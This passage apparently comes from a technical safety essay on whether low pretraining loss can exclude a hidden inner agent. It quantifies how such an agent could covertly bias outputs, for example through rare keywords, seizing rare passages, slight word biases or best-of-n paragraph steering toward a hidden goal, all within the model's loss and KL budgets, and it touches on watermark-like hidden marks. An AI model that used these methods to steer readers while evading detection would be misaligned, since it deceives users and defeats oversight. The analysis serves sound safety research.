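| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first row is the most favourable to the objection that small errors can hide an agent. There, noise reduces the departure's added prediction error by a factor of 2,000. But the agent has raised the token's probability only from 10⁻⁹ to 1.001 × 10⁻⁹, so for every time the token appears because of the agent, it appears a thousand times by accident. Anyone waiting for the token as a signal would almost always be responding to a typing error. For the token to appear mostly on purpose, the agent would have to add much more than 10⁻⁹ to its probability, and by the last row noise reduces the added error by less than 1%.

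The example also assumes that errors are spread evenly across the text, but real errors often come in clumps. A web page with the wrong character encoding may be gibberish from start to finish. A good predictor assigns a high probability to gibberish after a few tokens of it, but not in the middle of ordinary prose. Such a page therefore adds almost nothing to the probability of an odd token in the middle of a sensible sentence on another page, and only errors that interrupt ordinary text can add much to it.

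Noise can do only limited harm to the prediction of clean text. If a fraction η of the text is noise, the noisy distribution still gives every token at least 1 − η of its clean probability. A perfect predictor of the noisy text therefore has a loss on each clean token at most −ln(1 − η) higher than that of a perfect predictor of clean text. With 5% noise, that is about 0.051 nats per token. If the noise comes in whole passages instead, the same limit applies to the total added loss over a clean passage, which averages 0.00005 nats per token over 1,024 tokens. The average is lower because the predictor only has to infer once whether the passage is clean.

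### What experiments with noisy text found

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) on about 8 billion tokens of web text. They added sequences of random tokens amounting to 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

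If the clean loss was around 3 nats per token, typical of models this small, those increases are about 0.006 and 0.03 nats. The loss on the noisy training data must have risen far more. A token drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,256 has an entropy of 10.8 nats, so making 5% of the data random raises the average loss by up to about 0.4 nats. Nearly all of that increase is irreducible, so a developer who saw only the training loss would greatly overestimate how badly the model predicted real text.

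The small increase in loss on clean text is real prediction error, and a perfect predictor would have had less of it if the random sequences were long enough to recognise. Much of the increase seems to come from the models having spent part of their training on gibberish, since the gap shrank when Ru and colleagues compared models that had trained for equally long on clean text. They also found that the loss on the noise fell very slowly, so the models weren't learning its distribution efficiently. Their mathematical explanation assumes that clean and random text never start the same way, which is reasonable for garbled web pages but not for isolated typing errors.

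Models with a low loss on clean text could still differ in usefulness. In one comparison, Ru and colleagues drew the noise from a narrow range of tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. The resulting model had a lower loss on clean text, but simple classifiers that labelled text using its internal features were about 1.4 percentage points less accurate on average. The drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so the finding is weak evidence about the model's behaviour.

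Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, mixed the noise more closely into the text. They chose between 0% and 50% of the samples in a training set and replaced half the tokens in each chosen sample with random ones. They trained the same small model on sets of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, three times for each combination of size and noise. To describe the results, they added a quality term to the usual formula:

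L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

Q is the fraction of samples left clean, and the fitted value of γ is about 0.4. Under this fit, corrupting half the samples raises the loss by about 0.31 nats with 100 million training tokens, but by only 0.05 nats with 10 billion. The floor E did not appear to change with Q. That makes sense if a model can distinguish corrupted samples from clean ones within a few tokens, because with unlimited data it would then predict the clean samples almost as well as if it had trained only on them.

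Subramanyam and colleagues interpret the low value of γ as a sign that models are more robust to noise than standard theory predicts, but this seems to be a misreading. In their formula, the amount of usable data depends on γ divided by β, and since both are about 0.4, the ratio is almost exactly 1. Corrupting half the samples did about as much damage as deleting them. The model apparently learned little from the corrupted samples, but they didn't interfere with what it learned from the others.

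A much larger study, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), seems at first to contradict them about the floor. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues built 23 data sets from the same collection of web pages, some by filtering out offensive pages, duplicates or pages with short sentences, and others by having a language model rewrite the text. They trained over 100 models on each data set, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and found that every term of the usual formula changed with the data set, including the exponents and the floor. The best number of training tokens per parameter differed between data sets by a factor of up to 182 at the computing scale of Llama 3.1 405B.

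But filtering and rewriting change which text a model learns to predict, whereas Subramanyam and colleagues only damaged some of it. Ardalani and colleagues also tested their models on other kinds of text, such as legal documents and film subtitles. On those tests, the fitted E should approximate the entropy of the test text plus the KL divergence from the test text to the training text. A model trained perfectly on one kind of writing will still predict another kind badly, and the extra error looks like part of the floor even though different training data would remove it.

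Their fitted floors are also unreliable, though this doesn't give a hidden agent more room. For 59% of 299 pairings of training and test text, the standard fit put the floor, E, below 0.1 nats per token, which is far too low for human writing. The problem was worst where the two kinds of text differed most and where there were few results from large models. After Ardalani and colleagues stabilised the fits, the same broad trends remained in the exponents and coefficients, so those trends are more convincing than the floor values.

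However, *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports that random tokens can make training diverge, meaning that the loss climbs instead of falling. The experiments used models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, most of them larger than the models Ru and colleagues used, which didn't collapse even at 20% noise. The risk depended strongly on the type and amount of noise and on model size. Developers therefore have a practical reason to clean their data, which would also remove much of the small advantage that noise gives an agent.

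### Hidden marks that cost nothing

Companies use watermarks, hidden patterns in text, to recognise what their own models have written. The best watermarks don't reduce the quality of the text. But they depend on controlling something that a predictor doesn't control, so they don't show that a hidden agent could also leave its mark without reducing quality.

A language model produces only probabilities. A separate program called the sampler picks each token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. To write "yes" 80% of the time, for example, the sampler can generate a random number between 0 and 1 and write "yes" whenever the number is below 0.8. If someone replaces the random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key, "yes" will still come up 80% of the time. Anyone who has the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text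 follows them more closely than chance would explain.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) turned this idea into a scheme with a mathematical guarantee. The sampler first chooses tokens at random as usual and tracks how improbable the output is. Once the output contains enough randomness, the sampler combines it with the key to compute the numbers used to pick later tokens. Someone without the key cannot distinguish the marked model from the original by any feasible computation, however many queries they make. The guarantee depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

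The scheme, like a tilt, needs entropy. If a question has only one possible answer, there is no random choice in which to hide anything, and Christ and colleagues point out that any change to the answer would be detectable.

Google uses a related method, SynthID-Text, on the output of its Gemini models. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a sampler that picks each token by tournament. It draws candidates from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. A keyed function of the last four tokens gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, the higher score wins, and ties are settled at random. The winners go on to further rounds with new scores. The team compared marked and unmarked text in nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found that the mark didn't reduce quality.

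A tournament with one round and two candidates shows why the mark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%. In a quarter of the possible scorings, "yes" gets 1 and "no" gets 0, so "no" wins only if both candidates are "no", and "yes" comes out 96% of the time. In another quarter, the scores are reversed and "yes" comes out 64% of the time. In the remaining half, the scores tie and "yes" comes out 80% of the time. The average over all the scorings is exactly 80%.

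According to *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), a watermark leaves the distribution of text unchanged when the chance of any given text, averaged over all possible keys, equals its chance under the original model. The mark changes which random choices the sampler makes on a particular occasion, but not the model's probabilities.

An inner agent in a predictor would have to put the mark into the probabilities themselves. With the same keyed scores, it would give "yes" a probability of 96% after some openings, 64% after others and 80% after the rest. But the people who wrote the training text didn't have the key, and wrote "yes" 80% of the time after all three kinds of opening. The extra loss is 0.176 nats after the first kind, 0.061 after the second and zero after the third, an average of 0.059 nats per choice. The agent's probabilities still average 80%, but that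 doesn't remove the extra loss, because the loss compares each prediction with what came after that particular opening.

During pretraining, the text already exists, so there is no sampler for the agent to influence. When people later use the model to write, the sampler is usually ordinary software outside it. An agent could use earlier tokens as a source of random-looking numbers, as Christ and colleagues' scheme does, but it could still only change the probabilities of the next token. The main exception is software that always writes the most probable token. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in probability can then decide which one appears, with almost no increase in prediction error. The agent would still have no influence where one token is the clear favourite.

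A watermark in the training text can also enter a model's probabilities. *TextSeal* (2026) tested this by training a model with about 3 billion parameters on worked solutions that another model had written with a watermarked sampler. The trained model's predictions favoured the marked tokens by far more than chance would explain. Its scores on mathematics problems improved about as much as those of a model trained on unmarked solutions. The bias helps the model predict the training text, because that text contains the marked pattern. The pattern came from the person who chose the key, so explaining it doesn't require an agent inside the trained model. On text by people who had never used the key, the same bias would depart from the text's actual pattern and increase the model's loss.

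## How large a change of behaviour a small rise in loss can contain

A strong model has roughly 0.1 nats of reducible loss per token. Within that margin, an agent could produce a keyword the model almost never writes, change its behaviour drastically in a few contexts, bias its output slightly everywhere, or steer every paragraph towards some hidden standard. The amounts these changes add to the loss differ by a factor of billions.

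### A keyword nobody else writes

The commenter on *No, really, it predicts next tokens* gave the keyword a probability of one in a trillion at every token. If people never write it, the extra loss equals that probability, 10⁻¹² nats per token. Over the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, this totals about 16 nats. At 0.1 nats per token, the reducible loss over the same text is about 1.6 trillion nats.

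The figure of 16 is about how many times the model would produce the keyword if it wrote 15.6 trillion tokens itself. Whenever a model gives a small probability to something people never write, its total extra loss in nats is the number of times it would be expected to write that thing in the same amount of text.

The commenter also supposed that the agent writes the keyword when it sees an exceptionally good opportunity, rather than at random. If one token in a trillion offers such an opportunity, and the model then gives the keyword a probability of 99.9%, the tokens people actually write share the remaining 0.1%. This raises the loss by −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, on that occasion. Averaged over all tokens, the increase is 6.9 × 10⁻¹² nats, which is about seven times the increase from writing the keyword at random but still negligible.

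### Drastic changes in a few contexts

By the same arithmetic, a departure that adds c nats at a fraction f of tokens adds f × c nats to the average loss. Taking 99.9% control of a token adds 6.9 nats at that token, so an agent that does this at one token in a million raises the average loss by 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats. If the average loss could rise by 0.1 nats, the agent could take that much control of about one token in 70.

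An agent can take over a whole passage while adding only about as much loss as one badly predicted token. Suppose that at the start of a 1,000-token passage the model gives 99.9% of its probability to texts the agent wants, and 0.1% to the texts people write, in their correct proportions. Once the first few tokens of a human-written passage have ruled out the agent's texts, the model predicts the rest as well as it would without the agent. The extra loss totals 6.9 nats, however long the passage is.

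Doing this in one passage in a thousand adds 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token, the same as controlling one token in a million. Doing it in every passage adds 0.0069 nats per token, or 7% of the reducible loss, but a model that did so would write the agent's text 999 times out of 1,000 when asked to write a passage from scratch. Anyone using the model would notice within a minute, so an agent could not hide this way. The example does show that average loss only loosely constrains what a model writes when it generates its own text.

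### A slight bias everywhere

A small shift in probability adds little loss because the extra loss grows with the square of the shift. Suppose that one token in ten is an even choice between two options, such as a warmer and a cooler word for the same thing, and that the agent raises the probability of one option from 50% to 55% each time. This adds 0.005 nats of loss at each of these tokens, or 0.0005 nats averaged over all tokens.

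In a 1,000-token article with 100 such choices, the agent's preferred option appears about 55 times instead of 50. Chance typically moves that count by about 5, so the bias makes little difference to any one article. In a 100,000-token book with the same rise in loss per token, the preferred option appears about 5,500 times instead of 5,000. Chance typically moves that count by only about 50, so the bias is about ten times as large as the chance variation.

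### The better of two paragraphs

An agent with some foresight could do better than nudge words one at a time. Suppose it secretly scores whole paragraphs, for example by how well each one disposes the reader towards a certain company. It wants the model's output to look as if someone had written several ordinary paragraphs independently and kept the one with the highest score. The model can do this without writing the discarded paragraphs, because any distribution over paragraphs fixes a probability for each next token. The extra losses on the tokens add up to the extra loss on the paragraph. Working out the probabilities would take a lot of looking ahead, but the loss depends only on the probabilities themselves.

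Developers do this openly with a method called best-of-n, in which they draw n outputs from a model and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. The usual formula for how far this moves the output is ln n − (n − 1)/n. It measures the divergence of the altered output from the original, whereas training loss uses the opposite direction. Both divergences follow from the same short derivation.

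Let u be a paragraph's rank, meaning the share of ordinary paragraphs that score below it. For ordinary paragraphs, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n paragraphs has a rank below u only if all n do, which has a probability of uⁿ, so the density of its rank is n uⁿ⁻¹. The altered model therefore multiplies each paragraph's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, and nothing else enters either divergence. With the integrals running from 0 to 1:

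KL(altered ‖ ordinary) = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

KL(ordinary ‖ altered) = −∫ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = n − 1 − ln n

The first line uses ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln u du = −1/n. The second line, which is the extra training loss, uses ∫ ln u du = −1.

| Paragraphs to choose from (n) | How often the result beats an ordinary paragraph | Usual formula, nats per paragraph | Extra training loss, nats per paragraph | Extra training loss per token, for 100-token paragraphs |
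|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.40 | 6.70 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.62 | 94.4 | 0.94 |

The two directions of the KL divergence are close at n = 2 and far apart at n = 100. Training loss is averaged over human text, which contains many poor paragraphs, and the altered model is penalised heavily for giving these almost no probability. The usual formula misses most of this penalty because it averages over the altered model's own text, which almost never includes a poor paragraph. If loss can rise by 0.1 nats per token, or 10 nats per paragraph, an agent could choose the best of about 13 candidate paragraphs each time. The usual formula would wrongly put that number at about 60,000.

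*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the usual formula for best-of-n divergence is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula for divergence in the direction that training loss measures can also be too high. For the same two outputs at n = 2, it gives 0.31 nats, but the true figure is 0.14. This hardly matters for paragraphs, because the formula is nearly exact when every output is very improbable, and almost any particular run of 100 tokens is very improbable.

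An agent can achieve a given effect with a smaller rise in loss than n − 1 − ln n. It could write an ordinary paragraph half the time and the best of a thousand the other half. The model would then give every real paragraph at least half its original probability, so the loss would rise by at most ln 2 nats per paragraph, or 0.007 nats per token. The result would beat an ordinary paragraph 75% of the time. Always choosing the best of three does equally well but raises the loss by 0.009 nats per token.

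### Whether small departures can be ignored

According to the post, small deviations are no concern in a takeover, and only rare ones might be. The better-of-two model is a fair test of this claim because its deviations are very small. It uses 3% of the reducible loss, and by Pinsker's inequality it moves at most four percentage points of probability per token on average.

The change is large at the level of paragraphs. Paragraphs that would ordinarily rank in the top tenth by the hidden standard make up 19% of the output, and those that would rank in the bottom tenth make up 1%. These shifts accumulate over an article because they all favour the same standard. If an article has ten independent paragraphs and is scored by the sum of their ranks, it scores higher than an ordinary article of the same length about 92% of the time.

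These changes may not amount to a takeover. The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is never more than n, so the better-of-two model can at most double the frequency of any particular paragraph. If people would write a catastrophic set of instructions once in a billion paragraphs, this model would write it at most twice in a billion. The author's claim therefore seems right about a single drastic act, but it fails for an agent that achieves its goals by influencing millions of readers or biasing thousands of small judgements in a long project.

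### What a capable agent can do within a small KL budget

After pretraining, developers often train a model further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the pretrained version. A small literature examines how much a capable agent could misbehave while keeping that divergence within a given limit. These papers use KL(agent ‖ pretrained model), the opposite direction from training loss, so their results must be converted before they apply to loss.

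*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that has to stay close to an imitator of trusted people. It starts from the fact that even if the agent and a trusted person both have a small KL divergence from the imitator, the agent's divergence from the person can be large. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, while the imitator and the agent each press it 0.5% of the time. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the person's is 0.005 nats, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes does what the person never would. The same applies to pretraining, as in the keyword example, because a low loss makes only KL(text ‖ model) small.

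Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every possible program that could have produced the behaviour so far and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never yet happened, then pursues a given goal as well as possible. No data from before the event can distinguish the two programs, so the imitator must give the longer one some weight. If the switch takes an extra 100 bits to describe, the longer program gets at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight of the original. An agent can then follow the longer program while diverging from the imitator by at most about 69 nats in total, however long it keeps acting. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

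The theorem doesn't apply here, because it concerns an agent trained with rewards on top of an honest imitator, and the ideal imitator is impossible to compute. The reasoning behind it partly applies, since a predictor that has predicted the past well still can't rule out simple, inhuman behaviour in situations it hasn't met. This uncertainty is honest and doesn't require a hidden goal, though an agent could exploit it.

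Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model, continue a conversation between a teacher and a student, and trained an agent to write the teacher's lines. They rewarded the agent for how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself assigned silence a higher probability. Averaged over 256 tokens, 20 nats is about 0.08 nats per token. Silences were no rarer in longer conversations with the same total budget, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

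The 10-nat budget shows how much the two directions differ for the same behaviour. With 10 nats, an agent can fully adopt a behaviour to which the pretrained model assigns a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. But if none did, assigning that behaviour a probability of 1 in 22,000 would add only 0.000045 nats per conversation to the pretrained model's loss, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token.

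*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result about rewards that contain errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, an agent can achieve arbitrarily high average reward while its divergence from the pretrained model shrinks towards zero. The agent picks outcomes with a reward above some large t and raises their total probability to c/t, which increases the average reward by about c. As t grows, the agent departs from normal behaviour less often, and because the tails are heavy, the outcomes it picks were not too improbable under the pretrained model. If the errors are light-tailed, a small divergence limits the gain.

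The scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed in tests. The best text found for one of them was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

Pretraining has no reward, but the agent's own goal can take its place, and the condition on tails is then no longer needed. With the divergence reversed, as it is in pretraining, raising the top outcomes to a probability of c/t adds at most −ln(1 − c/t) to the divergence, or about c/t when t is large, even if people never produce those outcomes. The text that added about 13 nats in the agent's direction adds −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats, in the direction of training. Pretraining loss is therefore a weaker barrier to rare, extreme outputs than the KL penalties that both papers criticise. This concerns which models could exist at a given loss, not which ones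 training would find.

### How little of the loss a single ability accounts for

A small rise in loss doesn't show that a change is unimportant if abilities that matter a great deal to people barely affect the average loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory in which nearly every ability has such a small effect. In their account, a model learns many separate skills, called quanta, and either has each one or doesn't. It learns the most frequently useful skills first. The k-th skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α). As the model learns more skills, the total loss from those it still lacks falls along a smooth curve like the ones in real scaling data.

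"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured α at about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of small open models. At that value, the thousandth most common skill helps with about one token in 22,000, and the millionth with one in 40 million. If a skill reduces the loss by 2 nats each time it helps, the thousandth reduces the average loss by 0.00009 nats per token and the millionth by 5 × 10⁻⁸. Many skills would then affect the loss less than the departures of an agent that controls one token in a million.

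The evidence for the theory was only suggestive. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model's weights would have to change to predict each one better, and found groups that made sense, such as tokens that continue a numbered list. Group sizes fell off at roughly the predicted rate, with a slope of −1.24 against an expected −1.08 and an uncertainty of at least 0.2. But the loss on most individual tokens fell gradually as models grew, whereas the simple theory predicts a sudden drop. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that the groups often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory ignores how skills build on one another.

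Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) address the last complaint in a direct successor, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, by letting skills depend on earlier ones. In their account, what a model learns next depends on how often a skill is useful divided by how hard it is to build from what the model already has. They trained a network on 64 small logic problems that appeared with different frequencies. The loss on each problem dropped suddenly, at its own time, while the average loss fell smoothly over a period 22.6 times as long as the typical drop. This was a toy task, but *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports jumps hidden under the average loss of language models too.

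Direct comparisons show, without a theory of skills, that models with nearly equal loss can differ widely in a particular ability. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether models could define rare words after heavy compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits. A compressed 3-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family defined 47.1% of the words. An uncompressed model from the same family, a sixth of the size, defined 67.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points. The compressed model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 15.38 and the smaller model's was 15.29. Their losses therefore differed by 0.006 nats per token, twice the rise in loss from the better-of-two paragraphs.

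Other evidence, however, suggests that loss tracks ability closely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. Among the most heavily compressed models in *Saying, Not Knowing*, those whose perplexity rose most also lost the most definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

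These findings are compatible because ordinary training on the same text seems to improve abilities in much the same order, which makes loss a good guide to a model's progress, while compression damages them in a different order and makes loss unreliable. Even a change in the training recipe can make loss a poor guide to how well a model will perform after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay, the setting that controls how strongly training shrinks the weights. The lowest loss was 2.609. Two versions with higher losses, 2.621 and 2.706, did noticeably better than the lowest-loss version on reasoning problems after fine-tuning.

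A model with an inner agent would differ from one without it in a much stranger way than models trained with different settings differ from each other, so the regularity in ordinary training gives little assurance about inner agents.

### The precision that would exclude each departure

A low loss rules out a departure only if the model's reducible loss is smaller than what the departure would add.

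| Departure | Extra loss, nats per token | Share of a reducible loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A keyword with a probability of 10⁻¹² at every token | 10⁻¹² | 0.000000001% |
| 99.9% control of one token in a million | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.007% |
| Even choices moved from 50% to 55%, at one token in ten | 0.0005 | 0.5% |
| Every 100-token paragraph like the better of two | 0.0031 | 3% |
| Every 100-token paragraph like the best of ten | 0.067 | 67% |

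A reducible loss of 0.1 nats is already low enough to exclude an agent that makes every paragraph look like the best of 20, or one that has 99.9% control of a twentieth of all tokens and makes a new departure at each. If the loss fell by a third, which could plausibly happen within one or two model generations, it would also exclude an agent that makes every paragraph look like the best of ten.

Ruling out a hidden agent that picks the better of two paragraphs would take a reducible loss of 0.003. With the 2024 Chinchilla constants, the 405-billion-parameter example would need about 60 million times as much computing power to reach that level, and about 2 trillion times as much to rule out the slight bias. These extrapolations are far too long to trust, and better training methods could reduce the computing power needed, but nobody is close. Researchers would also have to know the entropy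 floor that precisely, and the standard error of the 2024 estimate is 0.03, ten times the loss added by picking the better of two paragraphs.

To rule out 99.9% control of one token in a million, the loss would have to be within 0.000007 nats of the floor. To rule out the keyword case, it would have to be within a trillionth of a nat. No degree of precision would rule out a model that responds only to a keyword absent from the training text.

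## Why a recognisable departure is loss that training can remove

A strong model's reducible loss, about 0.1 nats per token, is large enough to contain every departure in the last table. This would settle the dispute in the objection's favour if an inner agent could make departures freely within that total. The best reply is that it can't. Most reducible loss comes from things a model hasn't learned or can't compute, and the model can lower it only by becoming more capable. The model can remove the loss from a departure without any new ability, by no longer making the departure. Training favours that improvement equally however much other reducible loss the model has.

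### Missing ability and removable loss

In the earlier example, the text continues "yes" 80% of the time, and the previous page always determines the answer. A model that ignores that page and always assigns "yes" a probability of 70% has a loss of 0.526 nats, all of it reducible. The model can remove 0.026 nats just by raising that probability to 80%, but it would have to learn to use the previous page to remove the remaining 0.500.

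Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, define the two parts by what a correction g, applied to the model's finished probabilities, could achieve:

calibration error = loss of the model − lowest loss that any g could reach

refinement error = lowest loss that any g could reach

The refinement error is the entropy floor plus any error that comes from ability the model lacks. If an agent had caused the 70%, its interference would be part of the calibration error.

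Some evidence suggests that most of the reducible loss comes from abilities the model lacks. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* attributes the loss from limited data to how little of the earlier text a model can use. Tokens far apart in a text are only weakly correlated, and a model can't learn a correlation weaker than the sampling noise in its training text, which is about 1/√P for P tokens. Training on more text therefore lets the model use more distant tokens. If the excess loss comes mainly from dependencies beyond the distance the model can use, two measurable properties of the text predict how fast loss falls with more data. The prediction closely matched the results for small models trained from scratch on Wikipedia articles and on machine-written short stories. The exponent measured for Wikipedia implies that halving this part of the loss would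 require a usable context about 14 times as long, which no adjustment to the model's finished probabilities could provide.

Limited size has a similar effect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies models that store more features than their m internal dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In its toy model, the resulting loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/m. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the corresponding exponent for open language models is 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1, but warns that the match doesn't establish the cause.

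*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) divides the loss in another way. The largest part at the start of training depends on how highly the model ranks the right token. A much smaller part depends on whether the model's scores suit those rankings, and training begins to reduce it only once the largest part is mostly gone. This suggests that the easily corrected part of the loss is small, but not that it ever reaches zero.

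The shape of a learning curve can't show how much of the remaining loss comes from each cause. According to *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026), too little data, too restricted a representation and incomplete optimisation can all produce similar curves. Of these, only incomplete optimisation could leave a departure in place. Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error reached their minimums at different times in a network trained to classify images, so the model with the lowest total loss still had some calibration error. But that network was trained on the same data many times, and they note that models trained on a very large data set once, as in most pretraining, are often well calibrated.

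### The post-processing gap

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) worked out how removable loss relates to bias for yes-or-no predictions. A post-processing function takes the model's probability v and returns v + η(v), where η is a correction that changes no faster than v does. The post-processing gap, or pGap, is the most that such a correction can lower the model's loss.

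They measure bias by the smooth calibration error, or smCE. Let y be 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no, and let f be the model's probability. Then smCE is the largest average of (y − f) × η(f) over all corrections η between −1 and 1 that change no faster than their input. It is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated. For squared loss, the average of (y − f)², they proved that:

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 × smCE

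The left-hand inequality matters here, because it means that any bias of this kind comes with loss that a simple correction would remove. Its proof is short. Pick any permitted η, and call the average of (y − f) × η(f) b. Now move every prediction by b × η(f):

new loss = old loss − 2b² + b² × (average of η²) ≤ old loss − b²

In the yes/no example, the model gives 70% when the true probability is 80%, so smCE is 0.1. Correcting the 70% to 80% lowers the expected squared loss from 0.17 to 0.16, a gap of 0.01, which equals smCE². For cross-entropy, Błasiok and colleagues apply the correction to the log-odds, ln(v/(1 − v)), instead of the probability v. The gap is then at least 2 × smCE², which is 0.02 nats here, and the actual gap is 0.026 nats.

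None of this requires the model to be near the best possible loss. The corrected model still has 0.500 nats of reducible loss, but its post-processing gap is zero, meaning that no adjustment to its output would lower its loss. That is enough for calibration. The reply to the objection depends on the same fact, because showing that a model has no bias of this kind only requires knowing that no simple correction would improve it, however far its loss is from the entropy floor.

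But minimising loss doesn't always close the gap. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, a simple method that can fit only an S-shaped curve to its input. Half the cases are "no", with inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are "yes", with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The S-shaped curve with the lowest loss passes through many values in between and is badly calibrated. Logistic regression can't represent the correction, but a deep neural network usually can, with a few extra layers.

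They also proved a version for training that minimises loss plus a penalty for complexity. If a correction raises the complexity by at most one unit, and each unit costs λ, then the best model's smCE is at most √λ, since otherwise the correction would pay for itself. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, brought this closer to ordinary practice. They used a finite training set, a standard penalty on the squared size of the model, and training that stops short of the optimum:

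smCE on the training data ≤ √(λ + optimisation error)

If λ and the optimisation error add up to 0.0001, smCE is at most 0.01. On new data the limit is looser, by terms that shrink as the training set grows. The proof assumes that correcting any permitted model yields another permitted model. Fujisawa and Futami showed that this holds for one classical method when it has a single input, but not when it has several, where they could prove only a weaker limit. Their result therefore supports the general principle but doesn't cover language models.

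### Biases that depend on the context

A correction based only on the model's probability will miss some biases. Suppose reviewers praise one company's products 70% of the time and a rival's 90% of the time, and the two are equally common in the text. A model that gives praise an 80% chance for both is perfectly calibrated, because praise follows 80% of its 80% predictions. But it still favours the first company, overestimating its chance of praise by ten percentage points and underestimating the rival's by ten.

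In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) deal with this by making the correction depend on the context too. Their auditor is a small network with k nodes that takes both the context and the model's prediction as input. They proved that, for all but at most (k + 2)/τ² values of n, if a network with n nodes has the lowest squared loss possible at its size, no such auditor can find an average bias above τ. If an auditor did find one, a network with roughly n + k nodes could combine the original network with the auditor's correction and lower the loss by at least τ². Since the loss starts no higher than 1, it can't keep falling that much with every small increase in size.

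With an auditor of 1,000 nodes and a τ of 0.01, there are about 10 million exceptional sizes. A size picked at random below a billion has about a 1% chance of being one of them. The bias between the two companies is 0.1 by this measure, so the result would exclude it at every size that isn't exceptional.

Rare contexts are much harder to cover, because the auditor's measure multiplies the bias by how often its context occurs. Complete control of one case in a million counts as a bias of only 0.000001. To exclude a bias that small, τ would have to be so low that there could be 10¹⁵ exceptional sizes, which is more than the number of nodes in any network built so far.

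In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues extended the argument from single yes-or-no predictions to whole passages written by language models. They sorted a model's possible answers into classes by any rule, such as whether an answer names Paris. The correction raises or lowers the probability of the model's most likely class, by an amount that depends on that probability. They proved that a model is calibrated about its most likely class exactly when no such correction would lower its loss.

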